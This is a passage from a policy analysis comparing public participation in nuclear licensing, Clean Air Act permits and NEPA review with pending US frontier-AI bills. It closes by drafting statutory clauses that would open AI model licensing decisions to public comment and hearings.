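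The number of cases is uncertain too. The NRC expects up to nine new reactor applications a year and 18 renewal applications over the whole period, or fewer than 13 a year in total. To reach 15 contested cases a year, opponents would have to challenge nearly all of these and a few others, yet nobody challenged Clinch River. With ten cases a year, the savings would fall by about a third.

The estimate also includes proposals that the NRC did not adopt. The NRC had expected petitioners' average cost to rise from $296 to $328 an hour once every organization had to use a lawyer. Dropping that requirement would add about $4 million to petitioners' savings if nothing else changed. But the NRC also dropped separate rulings on standing and early argument on the merits, which were meant to save work. The National Law Review summary confirms that the NRC kept the changes it had credited with substantial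 savings, mainly earlier hearings and strict deadlines. A total near $50 million is therefore still plausible if there are 15 cases a year, but $51.7 million is not an estimate of the final rule's effect.

Over 75 cases, the savings average about $690,000 per case, including about $290,000 for the applicant. That is very little for a reactor that costs billions. The calculation counts only working hours, so it leaves out a more predictable license date, which is probably the benefit developers care about most. Orrick expects that predictability to help them with planning and financing. The calculation also leaves out the cost of any safety problem that a shorter hearing might miss.

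### Do petitions change air permits?

Petitioners against air permits have at times been very successful. In *When Maybe Is Good Enough*, a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, Evans and van der Vaart (2011) used EPA's petition database to count decisions under the Obama administration up to about the end of 2010. About 18 of the 19 favored the petitioners. Both men worked in North Carolina's air permitting office, whose decisions EPA could overrule, and they were plainly annoyed.

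Evans and van der Vaart complained that winning a petition often changed little. In many of the orders granting petitions, EPA found only that the state had not answered a comment properly, not that the permit broke the law. In the case of the J.P. Pulliam power plant in Wisconsin, EPA said it was "not clear" from the state's response whether there had been an error. Evans and van der Vaart thought EPA should then have denied the petition, because the Act requires the petitioner to demonstrate a violation. They expected the state to write a longer explanation, perhaps more than once, and leave the permit as it was.

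Their argument that the law did not require states to answer comments at all is out of date, because EPA has since written that duty into its regulations. They also described permits as held hostage while EPA and the state went back and forth, but an existing plant that applied on time can usually keep running in the meantime. They are still right that a petitioner who wins a better explanation may be no safer than before. The explanation could, however, help her see whether the permit's monitoring is adequate.

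The count covers 19 decisions over about two years, while well over 10,000 plants have operating permits. Petitioners choose the permits that look weakest to them, or the plants they most dislike, so the count doesn't show that states got 95 percent of their permits wrong. The result also depends on who runs EPA. Under the next administration, the agency denied the petitions against the Utah coal plant, the ExxonMobil plant in Texas and Bullseye Glass.

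EPA often misses its 60-day deadline, sometimes by much more than in the Bullseye case. It took about 18 months to answer the Sierra Club's April 2016 petition in the Utah case, and about as long in the Texas case. Its order on the Edgewater power plant in Wisconsin, which Evans and van der Vaart cite, came in August 2010 on a petition numbered as a 2009 filing. These cases became known because someone appealed or wrote about them, so they may be slower than most. A late answer mainly hurts the petitioner, since the permit normally stays in force in the meantime.

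### How much of NEPA's delay comes from the public?

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines* (2020) is the usual source for how long environmental review takes. It covers 1,276 statements for which agencies issued a final decision between 2010 and 2018. The process took an average of 4.5 years from the notice of intent to the decision. The median was lower, at 3.5 years, because a minority of very slow reviews raised the average.

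On average, about 58 percent of that time passed before the agency published a draft. About 32 percent passed between the draft and the final statement, when staff had to take and answer comments, and the rest came afterward. So even if agencies had skipped the comment stage and published their drafts as final, the average review would still have taken about three years. Some agencies probably take longer over the draft because they expect hostile comments and lawsuits, but the timeline data cannot show how many.

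Estimates of how often people sue under NEPA vary widely. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) examined 1,499 federal cases from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that people challenged about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court. In *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Bennon and Wilson (2023) examined 355 projects with impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 percent of these projects in court before construction, and nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

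These results are compatible. Most NEPA decisions, and most of Ruple and Race's total, are routine exclusions that nobody would bother to challenge. Bennon and Wilson counted only large projects, so their figure is more relevant to a company planning a solar farm that needs an impact statement. But many solar farms never need a federal impact statement, so it does not describe the whole industry.

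The Breakthrough Institute, which favors faster permitting, reviewed 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). Agencies won about 80 percent of them, and the cases ended on average 4.2 years after the agency had published its review or permit. Bagley's supporters can fairly question the benefit to society of years of litigation that left the decision standing. But agencies may win so often because the threat of a lawsuit made them do the study properly. A project can also sometimes go ahead during an appeal, so the 4.2 years are not all delay.

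Projects that changed because of a comment are much harder to count. The Council on Environmental Quality's *The National Environmental Policy Act: A Study of Its Effectiveness After Twenty-five Years* (1997) relied on the views of people who had taken part in reviews. Some citizens saw the process as one-way communication in which agencies made little use of what they said. Serge Taylor was more positive in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. He argued that outside critics gave environmental specialists inside the agencies more influence over projects. If he is right, a project can change before anyone comments on it, and comparing the draft and final environmental impact statements would miss that change.

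### Who takes part, and do they accept the result?

The best evidence for Bagley's view of who participates comes from local government. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. The speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners. About 63 percent opposed the new housing under discussion, and about 15 percent supported it. People who might have moved into the new homes did not yet live there and seldom spoke.

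Federal licensing has a similar problem, because everyone who would use a reactor's electricity benefits a little and the neighbors bear most of the risk. The comparison is limited, though, because a reactor opponent must present specific evidence, and the applicant, which has the strongest interest in a license, is always a party. The researcher in the AI example also differs from a homeowner protecting a view, because she has test results and has trouble getting anyone to look at them.

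The broadest study of the benefits of participation is Beierle and Cayford's *Democracy in Practice* (2002), which reviewed 239 American cases of public involvement in environmental decisions. They found that participants often improved the decision, and that intensive formats such as advisory committees and mediation did better than ordinary public meetings and hearings. They drew on cases that someone had thought worth writing up, which probably makes participation look better than it usually is. Even so, the differences between formats are a reason not to assume that three hours of five-minute speeches will bring the benefits of back-and-forth discussion.

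Public participation has generally not earned consent in the most contested nuclear cases. Private Fuel Storage, a group of utilities, applied in 1997 to store used reactor fuel on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in Utah, and the state fought the plan. In 2003 a board found the risk of an F-16 from a nearby Air Force base crashing into the site too high, so the company had to show that its casks would withstand a crash. It won on that point in 2005, and the NRC issued a license in 2006. Utah still did not accept the result after years of hearings. Within months of the license, the Interior Department refused approvals that the project needed, and nobody built it.

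The hearing had some value because it tested a serious safety question, even though Utah refused to accept the outcome. The case is also not typical, since a state government with lawyers and strong political reasons to resist is about the least likely opponent to be persuaded. People who are satisfied after a hearing tend not to sue, so a count of lawsuits leaves them out.

Comparing cases before and after the changes of 2025 and 2026 would be hard to interpret, because the NRC shortened its hearings while it was also losing staff, facing new deadlines and reviewing unfamiliar reactor designs. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Moves Forward With NEPA Overhaul*, the NRC has also told its staff to propose dropping the automatic requirement for an impact statement in certain situations. If simpler projects stop needing full statements, the average time for the remaining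 statements could rise even though each review is faster. Comparing projects within one department would avoid some of these problems. But the Department of Energy can now choose whether to publish a draft for comment, and it will probably do so for the projects that worry people most, which are also the ones most likely to end up in court.

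## Do existing laws or pending bills open decisions about frontier AI models to the public?

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to get a license before releasing an AI model. If Congress passed the two-sentence AI clause, with no right to comment in it, the researcher with the worrying test results might look for one in environmental laws. NEPA might apply to the license itself, and the Clean Air Act already applies to some of the data centers that train and run AI models.

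### Would an AI license trigger NEPA?

An AI license would probably count as a major federal action under NEPA. Since 2023 the Act has defined such an action as one "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility," and a Secretary who can forbid a model's release has substantial control over it.

The 2023 amendments also exempt an agency from preparing any environmental document for a nondiscretionary action if it has no authority to take environmental factors into account. This exception could defeat the researcher at once. The AI clause tells the Secretary to issue a license once the safety case shows acceptable risk, so the Secretary could argue that a data center's water use is no ground for refusal. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), where a truck safety agency did not have to study the exhaust from Mexican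 trucks because it had no power to keep them out of the country. The researcher would reply that "acceptable risk" is broad enough to cover environmental risk.

The need for a significant environmental effect is a bigger problem for her because of *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). When one reactor at Three Mile Island had its accident in 1979, the other was offline for refueling, and the NRC ordered the owner to keep it offline. People Against Nuclear Energy argued that restarting the undamaged reactor would harm the mental health of people living nearby. The D.C. Circuit held that the NRC had to consider this possible harm, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

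The Court accepted that NEPA covers harm to health, including psychological health, but only if a change in the physical environment causes the harm fairly directly. The neighbors' distress would come from their fear of another accident, and "a risk of an accident is not an effect on the physical environment."

Most objections to an AI model fail this test. If a model causes fraud, job losses or fear, the harm does not come through air, water or land. The researcher would have a stronger argument with evidence that the model could help someone release a toxic chemical, since a release would change the physical environment. But the Secretary would answer that a criminal, not the license, would cause the release. Appeals courts have disagreed about a comparable question, whether the NRC must study terrorist attacks on nuclear sites. The Ninth Circuit held in 2006 that the agency could not refuse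 to consider them, while the Third Circuit, relying on *Metropolitan Edison*, held in 2009 that an attack was too remote from the NRC's decision. After *Seven County*, a court would probably side with the Secretary.

A model's clearest physical effect is the electricity and water that data centers use to run it. But a license to deploy a model does not authorize any particular building, and *Seven County* lets an agency leave separate projects out of its environmental study. The argument for studying those effects would be stronger if Congress licensed the training of a model at a named site, because the Secretary's decision would then determine whether a specific facility could train it.

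Even if the researcher won on all these points, NEPA would guarantee her only an invitation to comment before the agency wrote its impact statement. That statement would cover turbines and cooling water, so her results on the model's safeguards would be largely irrelevant.

### The hearing on xAI's turbines in Memphis

People in Memphis, Tennessee, have had a public hearing on an AI company's permit, though it concerned the company's power supply. Elon Musk's company xAI runs a data center there called Colossus. *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the permit, says Colossus began operating in June 2024 and accuses xAI of unlawfully installing 35 gas turbines without permits. An xAI affiliate, CTC Property, later applied to the Shelby County Health Department for an air permit for 15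 permanent turbines.

In early April 2025, the county commissioners passed a resolution calling for the department to hold a hearing before deciding on xAI's air permit, according to the Memphis Flyer. Residents and elected officials spoke at a local high school later that month. People could also comment in writing, and the department received more than 1,000 comments, according to *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025). The department granted the permit on July 2.

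Commenters could object to the pollution and its effects on health. *Comment re* (2025), an April 28 letter from the patient group Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America, urged the department to deny the permit and cited reports of turbines that the company had not disclosed. The department's director, Michelle Taylor, told the Tri-State Defender that her staff had to answer comments "point by point," whether they were two lines long or highly technical.

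But according to Dries, in *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*, she also said that an air permit does not mean a project is healthy or benefits the public, only that the application "meets the legal requirement to pollute the environment." So a resident could argue that the turbines needed better filters, but had no legal basis for asking the department to refuse the permit because the data center was a bad idea. The department also had no authority over xAI's models, so it could not have acted on a comment about a dangerous flaw in one.

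The proceeding covered only the turbines in the application, and opponents complained that others kept running without a permit. On July 16, the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed to the local Air Pollution Control Board on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and one other group. According to the NAACP (2025), the appeal challenged both the permit and the department's decisions about the unpermitted turbines.

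In a later dispute across the state line in Mississippi, the xAI affiliate MZX Tech sought a construction permit for a site in DeSoto County. The draft permit fell under the Clean Air Act program for major sources in clean-air areas, so commenters had the broader right in section 165 to raise alternatives to the project. In a letter, the NAACP (2026) objected that the state had scheduled the hearing in Jackson, nearly three hours' drive from the site, on an election day, and had released its responses to the public's comments less than 48 business hours beforehand. If those details are right, the state met the requirement to hold a hearing but made it unnecessarily hard for people who live near the turbines to attend.

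Air permits are also an unreliable way to learn about new models. A developer that buys power from the grid may not need a permit for turbines, and one permit can cover a site that trains many models over several years. EPA's July 2026 proposal would let a state drop the comment period if it classifies the turbines as a minor source.

### Is there already a licensing system?

President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify, using a classified process to test their hacking abilities.

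Under section 3(c), these arrangements do not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Section 5(c) adds the usual term that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. The order does not provide for public notice or comment on the framework or on any individual model.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only" and cites events from that summer as evidence. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI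 "the green light" for a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

The center's comparison with licensing is persuasive about the practical effect, since a company that has just watched a competitor lose its product will hesitate to refuse a request. The comparison is less exact legally. No statute forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 without permission, so the government's approval was not a license in the APA's ordinary sense. That makes the public's position worse, because a private understanding between officials and a company may leave no order to comment on or challenge.

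Export controls do create a licensing system, because they can forbid a transfer without a government license. The main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the APA, including section 555. If Commerce used that statute against Anthropic, the researcher lacked even the minimal right to "appear" that she would have under the AI clause.

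The center wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override when the government restricts a model. Those protections would limit abuse of the power to restrict models, but they would not by themselves let the public comment before the government used it.

### Comment on rules in the FRONTIER Act

Several proposals in Congress would write federal oversight of frontier models into law. The most detailed public text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other cosponsors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

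Section 3(a) requires notice and comment for every regulation under the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this rulemaking authority as "narrow." The researcher could comment, for example, on the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and on which changes to a model require a new assessment. She could not use a comment to bring smaller developers under the law, because section 3(f) lets the government raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them.

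These comments would come early and apply to everyone. If a developer finished a new model two years later and the researcher found that its safeguards failed, the bill would give her no comment period in which to report the failure.

Under sections 3(c) and 5(c), the bill's new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private organizations to assess the largest developers, but would not license models. Expert panels could advise on those licenses, but the bill does not invite the public to comment on an applicant, even one the public suspects of being too close to the industry. Large developers would have to register before developing or deploying a frontier model. The registration covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and does not require the Under Secretary to approve the model.

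### What could she do about one model?

Section 4(d) of the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to publish a report on its model, including the results of its risk assessments, before or at the same time as it deploys the model. The developer can publish on launch day, which would leave the researcher no time to respond before the release. The report must include a way for individuals to contact the developer, so she could send it her results, but it would not have to answer.

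She could also use the confidential channel in section 4(g)(1), which lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary. The bill defines this as theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. Test results showing that safeguards could fail might not qualify. Section 4(g)(4) requires the Under Secretary to review developers' reports ("shall") but makes review of reports from the public optional ("may").

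A licensed organization must report on the risk controls of each of the largest developers at least every six months. Under section 5(j), the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving a report. Federal and state officials can question an overbroad redaction, but the researcher has no such right, and section 5(r) prevents her from using the Freedom of Information Act to get the government's copy.

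Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict an individual model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Before a provisional order, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. It then has ten days to apply for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must show the developer the evidence and bears the burden of proof.

Nobody else can request that hearing. This excludes hospitals and businesses that depend on the model, critics like the researcher, and even companies that the order binds because they knowingly act together with the developer.

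Section 8(h) requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions. It does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, which can last 45 days, or decisions not to act. The researcher probably could not go to court to challenge a decision not to act. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally may not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, and the word "may" in section 8 would make it hard for her to argue for an exception.

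There are good reasons to keep decisions closed to the public in the first days of an emergency, since the Secretary may need to act within hours and the evidence could explain how to build a weapon. Those reasons are weaker when the Secretary renews a final order after 90 days, and weaker still when the Under Secretary licenses an assessor.

### A review with a default permission

The American AI Security Act comes closer to licensing models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

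MeriTalk mentions no notice, comment period or hearing for outsiders in these reviews. The Commerce Department would write the regulations governing the reviews, and section 553 would normally require it to take public comments on those regulations. But that section exempts military functions, and the department might invoke the exemption for a process built around the NSA.

If the government does not complete the required process in time, the bill permits deployment. Applicants for air permits and reactor licenses get no such automatic approval when a decision is late. This protects a developer from an agency that delays acting on its model, as EPA did with the Avenal power plant. But it also means that an unreviewed model could reach the market because NSA had too few staff, and a shortage would be most likely when several developers released models at once.

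The short deadline would probably also prevent NEPA from applying. *Flint Ridge Development Co. v. Scenic Rivers Association* (1976) concerned disclosures that land developers had to file with the federal housing department. The disclosures took effect automatically after 30 days unless the department found them inadequate. The Supreme Court held that the department did not have to prepare an environmental impact statement, because it could not prepare one within 30 days.

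### Two unpublished drafts

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The senators had published no text in September, when Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters account of the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under those terms, a company could challenge a decision in federal court. The account mentions no similar right for anyone else.

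Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft under which the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. That could incidentally open the decision to outsiders a little, because court hearings and filings are normally public unless the judge seals them, and the researcher could ask permission to file a brief. But the judge could refuse, and there would be no case unless the department brought one.

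The table separates comment on general rules from participation in a decision about one model.

| Measure | Can the public comment on rules? | Do outsiders get notice, comment or a hearing on one model? | What does the developer get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | No provision | No; section 5(c) creates no enforceable rights | A voluntary process under section 3(b) |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Yes, section 3(a) | No; they can report incidents under section 4(g)(1) and read final orders under section 8(h) | Notice and a chance to be heard, section 8(e)(2); a hearing, section 8(j); court review, section 8(k) |
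| American AI Security Act (as MeriTalk describes it) | Probably, unless an exemption applies | None described | Permission to deploy if the government misses its deadline |
| Senate draft (**text not public**) | Not reported | None reported | A challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft (**text not public**) | Not reported | None reported, though a court case would normally be open to the public | A decision by a judge before the government can halt a model |

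### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The American AI Security Act is before two House committees. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

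Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. The reported changes would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit requirements, and override fewer state laws. They do not include a comment period or hearing on individual models.

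## What would a frontier AI licensing statute need to say?

None of the pending bills would let the researcher in the AI example comment on a specific model before its release. Congress could give her that right by expanding the two-sentence AI clause, and it could borrow much of the wording from other licensing statutes.

The scholarship on licensing frontier AI is less help, because it appears to contain little about the public's part in individual decisions. Most of it is about whether governments should require a license, and for what. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) would reserve licenses for the highest-risk activities and suggests that a license to develop a model could usefully supplement a license to deploy it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual path from notifying the government of large training runs to getting its approval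 for some of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points to industries where a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a license. *Certified Safe* (2024) aims to provide the first detailed design for approving frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites further work on the feasibility and pitfalls of licensing.

*Frontier AI Regulation* also reports two polls in which 52 and 70 percent of people supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. That support doesn't necessarily mean they want a say in the regulator's decisions.

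Public participation works best in a deployment license, because before training there is no model to test. If Congress licensed training too, the public could comment only on a plan and would need another chance to comment once the model existed.

### Make participation a condition of the license

The second sentence of the bare clause could become:

> The Secretary shall issue a license on finding that the applicant's safety case shows acceptable risk, but only after completing the steps in subsections (b) through (g) for that model.

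The U.S. Code's *Public notice and hearings*, part of the federal deep-seabed mining law, similarly lets the agency issue or transfer a license "only after public notice and opportunity for comment and hearings."

Section 165 of the Clean Air Act instead forbids a company to build "unless" the hearing has taken place. This gives the company a strong reason to make sure the agency holds a hearing, but the same wording in an AI statute could put a developer in violation because of the Secretary's mistake. "Only after" puts the duty on the Secretary. The words "for that model" matter because Title V's instruction to have good state procedures did not itself make a hearing a condition of each permit.

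Courts enforce such duties. In an opinion on Justia, the Ninth Circuit ruled against EPA over permits to release bark and wood debris into Alaskan waters because the agency had not given adequate notice and opportunity for comment before finalizing them. But a model may have millions of users by the time a court rules, and withdrawing it over one name missing from a mailing list would be excessive. The clause should therefore require courts to set aside a license if the Secretary skipped a step, unless the error was harmless.

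### Comment for everyone, a hearing for real disputes

A comment period is enough for most applications, but it cannot settle whether the developer or the researcher is right about a test. The clause could provide for both situations:

> Any person may comment in writing for 30 days. If a comment requests a hearing and raises a genuine dispute about a material fact, with supporting evidence, the Secretary shall hold a hearing on the record on that dispute.

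Thirty days is a common minimum comment period for draft permits, as in the EPA rules in the eCFR. The AI clause's sequence resembles EPA's old procedure for water permits, described in the Environmental Law Reporter (1980). The public commented on a draft, EPA answered significant comments and issued the permit, and people could then request a second hearing. Under the AI clause, that hearing would take place before the license took effect.

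Congress could choose an informal public hearing instead. Under the U.S. Code's *Petition for regulations; public participation*, EPA must hold one on a hazardous waste permit if it receives written opposition and a hearing request within 45 days. Under that wording, an agency can't refuse a hearing because it sees too little public interest. That was EPA's reason for not holding a hearing on the Hyperion wastewater plant, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

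A public hearing can also include questioning. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedures*, from a 1978 law on the fuels power plants may burn, lets interested persons question other speakers and government employees. Under a similar rule, the researcher could ask an official why the tests left out a known way around the safeguards. This would be faster than a trial, and people could do it without lawyers. But the Secretary could still base the decision on material the researcher had never seen, which a hearing on the record would prevent.

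The APA exempts military functions and decisions that rest solely on tests from formal adjudication. A later statute can override those exemptions only expressly, so the AI clause should state that it overrides them. The hearing need not be slow, because the APA lets agencies take evidence on a first license in writing if that does not prejudice a party. The NRC's three-member licensing boards are a model for who should preside, and the U.S. Code allows their members to come from outside the government.

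### Who may take part

The Atomic Energy Act's phrase "any person whose interest may be affected" works badly for a product with no fixed location. A better model is Title V of the Clean Air Act, which lets "any person" petition EPA:

> A person need not show that the license would injure them in order to comment, request a hearing or become a party.

The narrower phrase would keep out people with no stake in the decision, including some who only want delay. But requiring evidence of a genuine dispute already excludes most of them, without excluding a researcher who has good evidence but no special injury. The clause could also require anyone who requests a hearing to disclose who is paying for the request. Federal courts already ask for similar information from outsiders who file briefs in other people's cases.

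The clause must also state who can sue. In *NRC v. Texas*, commenting did not make Texas a party that could challenge a nuclear license, so an AI law should let anyone who commented seek review. But the Constitution requires a concrete injury, and Congress cannot waive that requirement, so the researcher might win the right to a hearing and still be unable to appeal the result.

### What the public can read, and when

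The researcher needs something specific to comment on. The clause could say:

> The Secretary shall publish the application, the test results, the proposed license conditions and a public version of the safety case, omitting only trade secrets and details that would materially help someone cause serious harm.

The AI clause would follow section 503(e) of the Clean Air Act, which protects trade secrets but not the contents of a permit. It should add that the outcome of a safety test is not a trade secret. Suppose a model refused 98 percent of requests for help with making a toxin. The developer could withhold the requests and the model's answers, but it would have to publish that rate.

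Congress could leave publication to the developer. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Secretary would not have to check redactions, but the report could come too late for anyone to influence the licensing decision. Congress could instead limit the full safety case to experts with security clearances. They would see more than the public, but there would be few of them and the government would choose them. A hearing panel could use this method for the material missing from the public version.

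Documents alone may not be enough, because an outside researcher normally cannot test an unreleased model the way the farmer in the reactor example can check a river gauge. The reactor and air pollution laws offer no close precedent for this problem. The clause could require the developer to give qualified researchers supervised access to the model during the comment period. That would create a security risk, but without access, most commenters could only look for mistakes in the developer's and the government's descriptions of the model.

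On timing, the clause could provide:

> The comment period begins when the Secretary has tested the model and published a draft decision with reasons.

EPA's general permit procedures in the eCFR follow this order, with a draft permit first, then notice and comment, and then the final decision. The NRC's new mandatory hearing comes near the start of the review. An early hearing would let the researcher suggest a test before the Secretary's evaluators finished their work. Congress can get some of that benefit by requiring the Secretary to publish the application as soon as it arrives. The researcher could then write in early without losing her right to criticize the results.

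If the Secretary relies on important new evidence after comments close, the public should have another 10 days to respond. Otherwise the developer could repair a weak safety case with a test that the public had never seen.

### Which issues count, and who gets an answer

A generous comment period is of little use if the Secretary can rule the researcher's subject out of bounds. To prevent that, the clause could say:

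> The Secretary may not exclude any issue material to the decision, including the accuracy of the safety case, the adequacy of tests and safeguards, foreseeable misuse, and safer ways to deploy the model.

The general rule comes from the D.C. Circuit's 1984 decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists*. The list follows section 165 of the Clean Air Act, which names subjects that people may raise, including alternatives to the proposed plant. Under an AI licensing law, the researcher could argue for a smaller release or stronger safeguards.

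Alternatively, the statute could let the Secretary define the issues by regulation. People would then not have to repeat the same argument about every model, which is a serious advantage when several developers release similar models each year. The clause could keep much of that advantage by allowing a regulation to settle a general question, such as which tests to run, while letting a commenter show that the answer does not fit a particular model.

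The Secretary should also have to respond:

> Before issuing a license, the Secretary shall publish a written answer to every comment that, if correct, could change the decision or a license condition.

Section 505(a)(2) of the Clean Air Act is a precedent for requiring written reasons, though only neighboring states are entitled to them. Congress could instead copy the NRC's June policy, under which staff consider comments "as appropriate." That would save the Secretary time if someone used AI to send 50,000 comments. But the Secretary could answer similar comments together, and mass campaigns tend to repeat a few points, as the form letters about CEQ's NEPA regulations did.

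An answer does not guarantee a safer model, as the petitions against air permits showed.

### Updates and emergencies

Developers change their models often, and a full proceeding for each change would be absurd. Exempting all changes would be worse, because a developer could license a weak model and then improve it. The clause could draw the line this way:

> This section applies to a modified model unless the Secretary publishes a finding that the change could not significantly increase a dangerous capability, create a new kind of serious harm or weaken a safeguard.

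This adapts the NRC's test for reactor amendments. Congress left that test out of the Atomic Energy Act and gave the agency 90 days to issue standards for identifying a significant hazard and for skipping public comment in an emergency, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2239*. Congress could likewise leave the Secretary to define a substantial modification. That flexibility would be useful because nobody can predict what updates will look like in five years, but it would also let the agency control how many decisions were open to the public.

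Section 504(d) of the Clean Air Act is another useful precedent for routine changes. It lets an agency issue one general permit for many similar sources after notice and an opportunity for a public hearing. The Secretary could likewise take comments once on a class of minor updates, such as fixes that make a model faster, and let developers use the resulting license without a new proceeding. The developer would propose a category for its change, but the Secretary would decide, subject to judicial review.

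An emergency exemption needs a tighter definition:

> The Secretary may license a model without waiting for comments only if delay would probably cause death, serious injury or major damage to essential services.

The NRC's definition of an emergency covers lost electricity. Under an AI licensing statute, a developer's lost revenue should not count as an emergency, but the need for an urgent security fix to a model that hospitals depend on might.

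Anthropic's draft bill offers an alternative for the opposite problem, stopping a model in an emergency. According to Baker Botts's summary, a federal judge could halt a model only if officials foresaw that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. These thresholds limit the government's discretion, but officials may have no reliable way to estimate the harm in a few hours. A judge would be more independent than the Secretary, though probably slower and less familiar with the evidence.

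The clause leaves decisions on emergency licenses to the Secretary, who may not delegate them. Section 505(b)(2) of the Clean Air Act similarly bars the EPA Administrator from delegating decisions on petitions. An emergency license would last 60 days, and the comment period would open within the first week.

The statute should also bar the Secretary from approving an irreversible deployment this way. In *Sholly*, the gas at Three Mile Island had already gone into the air before the opponents won. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies if a later hearing goes against it.

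### What happens when time runs out

Congress could set these deadlines:

> The Secretary shall decide within 75 days of receiving a complete application, or within 150 days if there is a hearing. Missing a deadline does not grant the license.

Section 165(c) of the Clean Air Act also sets a deadline without automatic approval, so a company still waiting after the deadline has to ask a court to order a decision. The American AI Security Act would instead grant permission by default if the government missed its deadline. This would put the burden of delay on the government, which controls its own staffing, but would expose the public to the risk of a model that officials had not finished examining.

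A statute can also reduce the delay from a hearing by letting operation begin before the hearing ends. Congress once let the NRC issue a temporary operating license for a reactor if everything except the hearing was complete. The plant began at no more than 5 percent of full power. Its operator could apply to increase power in stages, and any person had 30 days to file a statement on each request. The later hearing went ahead as if the temporary license did not exist. The authority to issue new licenses of this kind expired at the end of 1983, according to the U.S. Code. For plants with combined licenses, the Code still requires the NRC to allow interim operation during a pre-startup hearing if it finds reasonable assurance of safety.

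The AI version would be a limited deployment, perhaps to a capped number of customers, that the developer could withdraw. It would be available only after the Secretary had tested the model and answered the comments.

The deadline also needs a clear starting point, or the Secretary could delay by never declaring an application complete. The clause could treat an application as complete on filing unless the Secretary lists what is missing within 10 days.

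### No waivers

Finally, the Secretary should not be able to remove these rights later:

> The Secretary may add to the public's rights under this section but may not waive, shorten or narrow them by rule, order, policy statement or guidance.

Section 505(d) of the Clean Air Act is a partial precedent, because it stops EPA from waiving the right to petition for major sources. The proposed clause mentions policy statements because the NRC used one to move the mandatory reactor hearing. The NRC argued that the Atomic Energy Act gave "no other direction regarding the process, scope, or timing." The other subsections give direction on those points.

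A ban on waivers might prevent the Secretary from using a better procedure, since AI may change faster than Congress can amend a statute. Congress could allow waivers for good cause, with published reasons, but an agency under pressure to move quickly will usually find good cause. A safer compromise would require a report on the procedure to Congress's oversight committees after three years and leave any reduction in public rights to a new statute.

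### Two timelines

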